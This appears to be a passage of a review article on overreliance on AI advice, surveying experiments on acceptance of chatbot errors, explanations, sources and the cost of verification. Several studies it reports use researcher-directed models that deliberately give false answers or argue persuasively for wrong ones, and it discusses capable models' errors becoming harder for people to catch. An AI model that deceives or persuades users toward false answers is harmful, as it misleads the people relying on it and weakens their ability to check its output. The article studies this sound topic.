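The drop in "I don't know" responses is unsurprising, because people who ask a source and get an answer can give that answer instead. But the share of correct answers without payment also fell, from 27.5 to 9.2 percent across the three studies that recorded it. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps, they would have given as many correct answers as before, and errors would have replaced only blanks. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, some participants must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

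Payment helped somewhat. It cut the average number of requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in the second study, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the third. When AI advice was available, payment raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in each study. It also raised the share of "I don't know" answers in the third and fourth studies, but that share stayed far below the level of people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to answer "I don't know", but they did not find this in any of the three studies. Based on the second study's averages, a paid participant would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

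### Wrong answers after right ones

In real use, people have usually come to trust an assistant somewhat before it makes a mistake. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. The 917 people in the final sample answered nine questions in three rounds, each round about a different subject, such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. All the answers were in a set of short online videos. One group had only the videos, and a second could also ask an assistant that had access to them. For a third group, the same assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third, where more than 90 percent of its responses were wrong.

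In that last round, participants who answered without watching the relevant part of the video were right about 20 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 29 points lower for short videos and 32 points lower for long ones than that of people who had no assistant and had not watched either. These unchecked answers made up 45 percent of all answers about short videos and 60 percent of those about long ones. People who had watched the relevant part lost only 5 to 9 points. But they had chosen to watch, so they may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

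Some participants grew suspicious when the assistant turned deceptive. People asked it and then checked the video for 15.7 percent of the questions about short videos, up from 7.9 percent when it was helpful. For long videos, the share rose from 9.9 to 13.8 percent. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every group. The experiment had no group whose assistant gave false answers from the start, so it can't show whether two rounds with a helpful assistant made people more gullible in the third.

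Using an assistant for longer might also change how readily people accept its errors, especially if it keeps information about the user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships on five consecutive days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no information about the participants for a third. After the last session, everyone had to come up with alternative uses for a household object. An AI gave them suggestions, some of which were impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving only plausible uses.

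Personalisation made no detectable difference to overreliance in this study. Compared with the third group, people whose model remembered them accepted an average of 0.12 more impossible suggestions, and those whose model had a profile accepted 0.17 more. Both differences were well within what chance would produce. The group with the remembering model did accept more of the plausible suggestions, but that isn't overreliance, and the result comes from an exploratory analysis. The researchers had planned the study to detect moderate effects, so they could have missed small ones. All three groups had also used a chatbot for five days, and the daily use itself may have made people more accepting. Participants in every group reported taking more of the model's advice as the days went by.

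### Customers and professionals

The experiments so far used assistants with no employer or brand behind them. But many people use language models that answer on behalf of an airline, a hospital or their own company, and they may assume that the organisation has checked the answers. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of such organisation-backed advisors, so they drew mostly on related work, such as experiments on AI-assisted search.

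Their review separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review's table measured reliance, but few measured scepticism. When a participant accepts a wrong answer, researchers therefore often can't tell whether the person never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. An organisation that wants to prevent the mistake would need to know which happened, because a warning can help only people who never doubted the answer, and a link to the source mainly helps those who doubted it but didn't check.

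Customers who accept a chatbot's wrong answer may not bear the whole loss. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site.

There is even less evidence on professionals, at least for language models. The table lists only one of the 18 studies as involving working professionals, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It compared tasks the AI could handle with tasks beyond its abilities. In another study, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to reach diagnoses, and a standard warning about mistakes did not change how they took its advice. The cleanest test would randomly give doctors either correct or deliberately faulty diagnoses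 from a language model, and compare both groups with doctors who had no model. The mammogram experiment described earlier comes close, but its suggestions supposedly came from an image-reading product, not from a chatbot that could give arguments for them.

Four experiments by Jones and colleagues offer indirect evidence of how much knowledge protects people from being misled. A language model discussed two-option questions about science, logic and probability with participants and argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. Pooling the experiments, the researchers estimated that the model would talk 82 percent of people out of a right answer they had held with 50 percent confidence, and 60 percent of those who had been 90 percent confident. If experts resemble the confident participants, they should be harder to mislead but could still often be misled. However, a student's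 confidence about a physics puzzle is a poor substitute for years of medical practice, and doctors can also examine patients and ask colleagues.

### The objection from artificial error rates

The chatbot in the puzzle experiments was wrong half the time, and the AI in the film experiments was wrong almost every time. Both error rates are far higher than chatbot users have learned to expect. Marcoccia and colleagues found that three newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) often answered their film questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one. A participant who assumes that the AI in the experiment is about as good as the one on their phone may have good reasons to accept its answers, and the acceptance rate would then measure how well the researchers hid the AI's unreliability.

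The film experiments used questions on which the advice was usually wrong. The researchers see this as a strength because, they argue, it means the results can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants could not have known that the tool was unreliable, and they received no feedback, so delegating may still have been sensible given what they knew.

Even with feedback, a reasonable person might change their mind slowly. Suppose someone remembers asking chatbots 100 questions and getting 95 right answers. A chatbot then gets four questions in a row wrong, and the person finds out each time. Their estimate of its accuracy falls only from 95 percent to 91 percent (95 out of 104). If the chatbot is unfamiliar and the person gives past experience only as much weight as ten answers, the estimate falls to 68 percent (9.5 out of 14). Both estimates are still well above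 the 46 percent that people scored on the reasoning puzzles by themselves.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a model's record of right and wrong answers affects how easily it persuades people. Participants first answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with the model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, on a question the participant was unsure about. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the model persuaded them in the fifth conversation 95 percent of the time after a perfect record, 80 percent after a mixed one and 61 percent after four wrong answers. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance because participants were so unsure of their answers.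 In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the model's record made little difference, with figures of 90, 88 and 89 percent.

These results partly support the objection. People did adjust when they had evidence to go on, so much of the acceptance in the other experiments may reflect missing information rather than a refusal to think. But the results also make the objection matter less in practice. If people accept answers at the same rate however accurate the AI is, their acceptance doesn't show that they judged its accuracy correctly. Outside the laboratory, they often lack feedback too, such as being told that a chatbot got a historical date wrong.

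In the film experiments, paying participants made them ask the AI less often and get more questions right, even though the payment gave them no information about how accurate the AI was. Some of the people who accepted wrong answers without payment must therefore have been able to do better but had too little reason to try. Their behaviour is still defensible, since doing better takes effort and nothing depended on their answers to questions such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Accepting wrong answers is harder to defend in the reasoning puzzles, where people could have found the error by thinking it through. Even with money at stake and feedback after each puzzle, they accepted 58 percent of the wrong answers.

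Jones and colleagues told their model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims, so their rates may not apply to chatbots that give wrong answers by mistake. Their third experiment compared these conversations with a bare message that stated a wrong answer and gave no reasons. The message concerned the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, the message changed the minds of 16 to 19 percent of participants, while the conversation changed 38 to 48 percent.

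Even if the objection is right about how to judge people who accept wrong answers, those people have still accepted errors. If people accept 80 percent of a chatbot's wrong answers, they accept an error in 40 percent of consultations when the chatbot is wrong half the time, and in 1.6 percent when it is wrong one time in fifty. This assumes the 80 percent stays the same as errors become rarer.

### Whether people would catch rarer errors

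When errors are rare, people might accept a larger or smaller share of them. An error might stand out against a run of good answers, or the good answers might lead people to stop checking, as older research on complacency among people who supervise machines would suggest.

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest to testing whether rarer errors are harder to catch, because its last answer was always false and always concerned a question that participants had got right with high confidence. When participants had received feedback, 67 percent accepted the false answer after four right ones, compared with 21 percent after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the earlier answers made no significant difference (38 percent accepted the false answer after right ones and 48 percent after wrong ones). So rarer errors should be harder to catch when users find out that earlier answers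 were right, for example by running code that a chatbot wrote, but rarity may hardly matter when they never find out.

The fourth experiment used the newer GPT-5 as the advisor, with feedback throughout. The model won 83 percent of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, before it had any record. It won 90 percent after four right answers and 55 percent after a mixed record. Other participants, whom the researchers recruited to argue in the model's place, won 50 percent of their first disagreements and gained almost nothing from a good record. People seem to begin with a high opinion of a language model's advice and lower it when they see mistakes, so they have fewer occasions to lower it when a model makes fewer mistakes.

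People may also check answers less as they get used to an assistant. In the video experiment, the share of questions that people answered by asking the assistant without watching the relevant part of the video rose between the first and third rounds, by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. As models improve, their remaining errors may also be mostly on hard questions, which users tend to know less about. Jones and colleagues found that people who were unsure of their answer were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. This evidence suggests that people would catch a smaller share of errors as models made fewer of them.

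But four answers is a short record, and the difference between always right and always wrong is much larger than the difference between 90 and 98 percent accuracy. Testing realistic error rates directly would take a very large experiment. If one answer in fifty were wrong, researchers would need 50,000 questions to observe 1,000 wrong answers, about five times the 9,593 trials in Shaw and Nave's full data. They could save effort by planting one error late in a long series of right answers, but each participant would then provide only one observation.

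## What explanations do to the acceptance of wrong answers

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and many researchers have hoped that these reasons would help people catch mistakes. In the coat example, a reader who sees the explanation that the two changes cancel out may notice that the percentages apply to different prices.

Explanations can reduce overreliance in this way only if four things are true:

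1. The explanation of a wrong answer contains a visible flaw.
2. People read the explanation.
3. They recognise the flaw.
4. They then reject the answer.

If each of these four requirements held in 80 percent of the cases where the earlier ones held, explanations would lead people to reject only 41 percent of wrong answers. The argument also leaves out the possibility that readers who miss the flaw may find the answer more convincing than they would have without an explanation.

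### When the AI is no better than the person

By 2021, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them spot the AI's errors.

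Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Online workers labeled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. The AI scored 84 percent on the reviews, while unaided people in pilot studies scored 87 percent on beer and 85 percent on books. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65 percent and people 67 percent.

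About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's verdict, and for the LSAT it was a short written argument. Some groups saw reasons only for the AI's answer, and others also saw reasons for its second choice. An adaptive version added the second set of reasons only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for exceeding 90 percent accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

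People who saw only the answer and the confidence score judged 89 percent of the beer reviews correctly, better than both unaided people (82 percent) and the AI. When highlights for the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88 percent. No kind of explanation raised accuracy significantly above what people achieved with the answer and confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, these averages combined two opposite effects that roughly cancelled out. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that most people could judge correctly by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI fail on easy cases and learned to rely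 on it less, but they formed this hypothesis after seeing the data.

The adaptive version made people agree less with the AI when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who doubts the AI's answer to an LSAT question still has to find the right one among the other three. Explanations are also supposed to help people choose which of the AI's answers to accept. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues traced most of the loss on the LSAT questions to mistakes in that choice.

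### Paragraphs written by a language model

Highlighted words give a reader little to evaluate, so the fuller explanations that language models write might work better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants said they judged its answers by the explanations, the sources, and whether the explanations contradicted themselves.

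The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with one response from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype based on technology similar to ChatGPT's. They had prepared the responses in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity.

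Theta's responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether it came with a one-paragraph explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. Participants did not know this and never learned the correct answers. The last column of the table averages their accuracy on the questions Theta got right and those it got wrong.

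| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave no explanation, people accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Many participants would have picked the wrong option without Theta, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

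Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Kim and colleagues reported that the two increases did not differ significantly, and acceptance of wrong answers had less room to rise. Explanations also made people more confident, whether Theta was right or wrong.

Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. They helped less when the response included an explanation, lowering acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8 to 76.9 percent. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but opened none and 19.5 percent for those who had no sources. The people who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with.

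The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, though other chatbots' sources may not be. Several participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links could therefore worsen overreliance.

The best combination depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates in the table also applied to an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, people would be right 63 percent of the time with bare answers, 69 percent with sources, 72 percent with explanations and 74 percent with both. Sources alone would beat an explanation alone only if the AI was right less than about three quarters of the time.

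### Whether wrong answers come with visible flaws

Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of the 12 explanations they had prepared for wrong answers. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. The other nine were consistent, so a reader would have needed outside knowledge to find fault with them. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself.

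People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3 percent of those with consistent explanations. The analysis was preregistered, but it can't show that the contradictions caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less plausible anyway. The comparison rests on 155 responses, but more participants would not have solved this problem, because the questions would have been the same. A better test would edit the contradiction out of the explanation for half the participants.

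Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, they did not make explanations an effective safeguard. People accepted about 73 percent of wrong answers that came without an explanation, so a contradiction would have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. When an explanation contradicted its own answer, more than two thirds of the responses still matched that answer.

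The LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues gave readers even fewer clues that an answer was wrong. No automated method could write usable explanations at the time, so the researchers took explanations of the right answers from a preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option in the same tone. This made the comparison between right and wrong answers fair, but people had to see through arguments written to be convincing.

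Real models' errors may also be hard to see because their explanations leave something out. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined step-by-step explanations of moral judgments from six models that process both images and text. The most common fault was omitting a premise or a step. A reader can notice an omission only by working out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text.

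### Whether people read explanations

Most evidence on how people read explanations comes from their own reports. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's information and coded a sample of the replies. In the groups with explanations, 42 percent mentioned using them, but only 5 percent said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Others said they had used the highlighted words to get through the reviews faster. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people assessing factual claims said they used the AI's explanations 55.5 percent of the time when the AI was right and 48.1 percent when it was wrong. If these reports are accurate, people used explanations less when they most needed to find a flaw.

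The times recorded by Kim and colleagues also suggest that some people skimmed. The explanation of the right answer about Brazil is about 80 words, which takes about 20 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. But when there were no sources, adding an explanation increased the average time per question by only about 2 seconds when Theta was right and 10 seconds when it was wrong. People who saw a bare answer may have spent longer thinking, so these figures don't prove that anyone skipped the text.

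Participants could also write a follow-up question for Theta, although they knew they would get no reply. They did so 65 percent of the time when a wrong answer came without an explanation, but only 28 percent of the time when it came with one, almost the same rate as for right answers with an explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people fail to check in such cases because checking takes effort.

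### Whether people recognise the flaw

People can often find errors in an explanation when asked to look. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people read GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Some solutions contained one planted error, and each participant saw the same problem laid out in six ways. When the solution was a plain sequence of steps, people identified the step with the planted error 95.5 percent of the time and reported an error in only 7.7 percent of correct solutions.

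Participants most liked the layout that began with a plan and then carried it out. With that layout, they found the faulty step only 57.1 percent of the time and mistakenly saw errors in 19.2 percent of correct solutions. Asking users which explanations they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one that helps them find mistakes. The figures are uncertain because each is based on fewer than 50 judgments and the participants came from classes at one university.

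Park and colleagues tested whether 800 online workers could recognise errors in a model's reasoning. Each worker saw an image with a short scenario, the model's judgment of whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to contain a contradiction, an invented detail or an omission. They asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

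| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| With an omission | 39.4% |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% |

When an explanation contained no error, 15.5 percent of people still reported one. An omission raised that figure by only 24 points, compared with 54 for a contradiction. Across all the explanations, including intact ones, 50.4 percent of people reported an error when the text used words such as "might" and "perhaps", compared with 40.5 percent when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". The explanations concerned moral judgments, for which readers could not look up a correct answer, so people may recognize errors better on factual questions.

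In both experiments, the researchers told participants that there might be an error. Chatbot users get no such warning with each answer, and the ratings collected by Kim and colleagues suggest that they are much less likely to notice errors. When participants saw an explanation without sources, they rated how well the response justified its answer at an average of 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. With sources, the averages were somewhat further apart, at 5.99 and 5.44.

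### Whether a flawed explanation leads people to reject the answer

People who notice a flaw in the model's reasoning seem to discount its answer. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants who noticed the planted error rated their agreement with the model's judgment at 3.30 out of 7. Those who missed it gave 4.08, close to the 4.21 from people who read the reasoning without the error. But participants were not randomly assigned to notice or miss the error. The disagreement could have come first, since people who already disagreed with the judgment may have searched harder for errors.

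A flaw in an explanation is also a weaker reason to reject the answer than the argument for explanations assumes, because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, half the judgments agreed with the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, so a participant who rejected every judgment with faulty reasoning would have rejected many that the benchmark counts as correct. An explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a mistake in the explanation may reveal little about the answer.

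The first and third of the four requirements look weakest. Many explanations of wrong answers contain no flaw that an ordinary reader could catch, and people often miss the flaws that are there unless someone asks them to look.

### Persuading people and informing them

An explanation can persuade people, making them accept more of both right and wrong answers. It can also inform them, making them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When an AI is usually right, researchers can't distinguish these effects by measuring accuracy alone.

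In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), some explanations seem to have informed people. Eighty university students answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the model answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly. One group saw only the model's answers, and another also saw its explanations. A third saw expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used, and a fourth saw the probability the model gave to each option.

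| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT's explanations, students accepted more of its right answers, corrected more of its wrong ones, and scored above the AI's own 60 percent, though they still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. One possible reason for the improvement is that ChatGPT was defending answers it had actually chosen, so its arguments for wrong answers may have had flaws that the carefully written expert arguments lacked. Cohen and colleagues did not test this. The result needs repeating, because the experiment had only 20 students per group and ten questions. The paper also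 gives the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles, in which students had to find the missing panel in a pattern. That experiment had another 100 students, again with 20 in each group. Those given a language model's written explanations corrected 16.2 percent of its wrong answers, the lowest share for any form of advice, though the differences between the forms could be due to chance. In a smaller study, 27 students saw the AI's answer to such a puzzle and then an explanation. The explanation left their accuracy at about 49 percent but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Words may be a poor way to explain a visual pattern, but the two tasks also used different models, so it is unclear why the results differed.

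Explanations that stay close to the evidence may also cause less overreliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that consisted of relevant extracts from the evidence for a claim did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well a model's explanations inform people, which they call error verifiability. A reader first judges whether an answer is right from the question and the answer alone. The same reader or another then judges it with the explanation. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment of it was correct. The score is the average, over the four groups, of the share of correct judgments made with the explanation:

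v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Each group counts equally, regardless of size. Someone who accepts every answer therefore scores 0.5, because they get full marks on the two groups of right answers and none on the two groups of wrong ones. The table shows the score for two models' solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Group of answers | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and accepted without the explanation (v₁) | 0.47 | 0.07 |
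| Wrong, and rejected without the explanation (v₂) | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Right, but rejected without the explanation (v₃) | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Right, and accepted without the explanation (v₄) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Error verifiability (v) | 0.76 | 0.57 |

DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, solved 96 percent of the problems, and OLMo2-7B solved 75 percent. But DeepSeek's explanations almost always led the reader to accept the answer. Even when the reader had rejected a wrong answer without the explanation, the reader rejected it with the explanation only 26 percent of the time.

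The readers in this table are three small language models, not people. Zhu and colleagues also had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time without an explanation and 80.9 percent with one, so the explanations gave them no apparent help. The models' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The procedure let the models reason before judging a bare answer but required an immediate verdict when there was an explanation. The model results are therefore a better guide to how a hurried reader might respond than to how a careful one would.

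In most tests, more accurate models had lower scores because readers missed more of their errors. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as models becoming more persuasive as they become more capable. But much of the pattern may have a simpler cause, which is that a strong model gets the easy problems right, so its remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot however it explains them. Strong models also make few errors, and DeepSeek-V3 made only about eight on the 200 arithmetic problems. The pattern also had exceptions. On the competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90 percent of the time and had the highest score of the seven models tested.

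Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the explanations without changing the answers. Numbering the steps, using more formal language or shortening the text lowered all three models' scores on the arithmetic problems and had mixed effects elsewhere. Making the least confident explanations sound less certain usually raised scores by less than 0.02, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

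Two methods worked better, and both added information missing from the original explanation. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with other solutions to the same problem and marked the steps where they disagreed, which raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.08. This did not work reliably for factual questions, so a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten explanation noted where that model had found an error or could not verify the claim. This raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09. Only language models judged these rewritten explanations, so the gains for people are unknown. The method for factual questions also resembles a second opinion more than an explanation, and anyone with a model that can find the errors could use it to correct the answer before a user sees it.

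## When people check: the cost of verification and aids that lower it

Besides judging an AI's explanation, people can check its answer by opening a source, searching the web or working the problem out themselves, but these checks take time and effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh, perhaps without noticing, the effort of checking an answer against what they might gain by doing so.

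### A rule for when to check

A simple rule expresses the idea. Checking an answer is worthwhile when:

(chance the answer is wrong) × (chance the check reveals it) × (loss from the error) > cost of checking

This simplifies the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who give no such formula. They compare whole strategies, such as doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer or just accepting it. They also count mental effort as a cost and enjoyment as a benefit, while the example below measures all costs and benefits in money.

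Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a museum opens on Mondays. A wrong answer would waste a trip worth 20 euros. The chatbot gets one such question in ten wrong, and checking the museum's website would reveal nine in ten of those errors. The expected gain from checking is 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.80 euros. If the person values their time at 12 euros an hour, or 20 cents a minute, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than nine minutes. The table varies one of these numbers at a time.

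| Situation | Expected gain from checking | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|
| The museum question | 1.80 euros | 9 minutes |
| The chatbot is wrong only one time in 100 | 18 cents | 54 seconds |
| The check reveals only one error in ten | 20 cents | 1 minute |
| An error costs only 10 cents | 0.9 cents | 3 seconds |

The last row resembles many online experiments, in which an error costs the participant a few cents or nothing. The second row shows one reason people might check less as AI systems improve, even if they think carefully about when to check.

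People also have to guess how likely an answer is to be wrong. Someone who believes the chatbot errs one time in 100, when it errs one time in ten, will skip checks that would have been worth several minutes.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five studies published in 2023. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. In a pretest, all six people who tried the smallest mazes solved every one.

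Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the error by tracing the path, without solving the maze. A third group got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which took more effort to follow. Everyone practised with feedback first but got none during the test.

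Vasconcelos and colleagues show the overreliance rates in charts and report the differences between groups as estimates from a statistical model. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, because the range around one of them extends past 150, and two percentages can't differ by more than 100. On that assumption, the table shows how each change would affect a person who accepted 50 percent of wrong suggestions. The last column converts the 95 percent interval around each estimate in the same way.

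| Change | 50 percent would become | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze instead of medium, suggestion only | 2% | 0–7% |
| Highlighted path added, small maze | 46% | 10–84% |
| Highlighted path added, medium maze | 29% | 11–58% |
| Highlighted path added, large maze | 15% | 6–29% |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium maze | 16% | 6–36% |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, large maze | 16% | 7–33% |
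| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per maze, large maze | 28% | 19–40% |

People accepted far more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones, where they could easily find the exit themselves. The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the large mazes, where it saved the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium mazes too. They also conclude that it made no difference in the small mazes, but the estimate for those mazes is too uncertain to support this. Written directions were no better than the bare suggestion at any size.

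In a small follow-up, the researchers made the errors in large mazes even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The blue path both shortens the check and makes it more likely to reveal the error, so the result can't show which effect mattered.

The effect of the bonus fits the rule. Participants earned about 12 dollars an hour. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check gains them an average of 0.2 cents when the bonus is 1 cent, which is worth less than a second of their time. When the bonus is 50 cents, it gains them 10 cents, worth 30 seconds. Anyone who checked when the bonus was 1 cent must have had another reason, and a few participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

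The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions.

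These explanations made errors unusually easy to spot, because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules of the maze. A language model's argument for a wrong answer often has no such visible flaw. The researchers tried to keep trust out of the studies by not telling participants how accurate the AI was and by giving it no name or personality, so the studies can't show how much trust matters.

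### Checking has to be cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Mazes are an exception, since tracing a path is much quicker than finding one. In the hotel-review experiments, highlighted words showed people what had influenced the classifier but gave them no way to find out whether the reviewer had ever stayed at the hotel.

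Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly suggest that the AI's explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiments may not have saved people any effort. Judging whether a review was positive may have been easy enough without an explanation. On the law-school questions, reading and testing the AI's argument may have taken as much effort as answering the question.

This theory is easy to apply after the fact, because whenever an explanation helps, one can say it made verification easier. A stricter test would first measure how long people take to solve each task and to check an answer with each kind of explanation, and then predict which explanations will reduce overreliance. The maze studies come close, since the researchers predicted most of the results from the difficulty of the mazes and the explanations.

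Blanchard and colleagues argue that a source makes a chatbot's answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation may make the answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This would explain why participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were less likely to accept wrong answers when they were given sources.

### Passages and explanations compared

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia material to be as misleading as possible. One group saw only the claim, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search system, and a third saw the claim with ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78 percent of the claims correctly. The table gives each group's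 accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got right and on those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People were 73 percent accurate with passages and 74 percent accurate with explanations, compared with 59 percent when they saw only the claim. Those given passages took two and a half times as long as those given explanations and were no more accurate on average. Copying ChatGPT's verdict every time would have given 78 percent accuracy.

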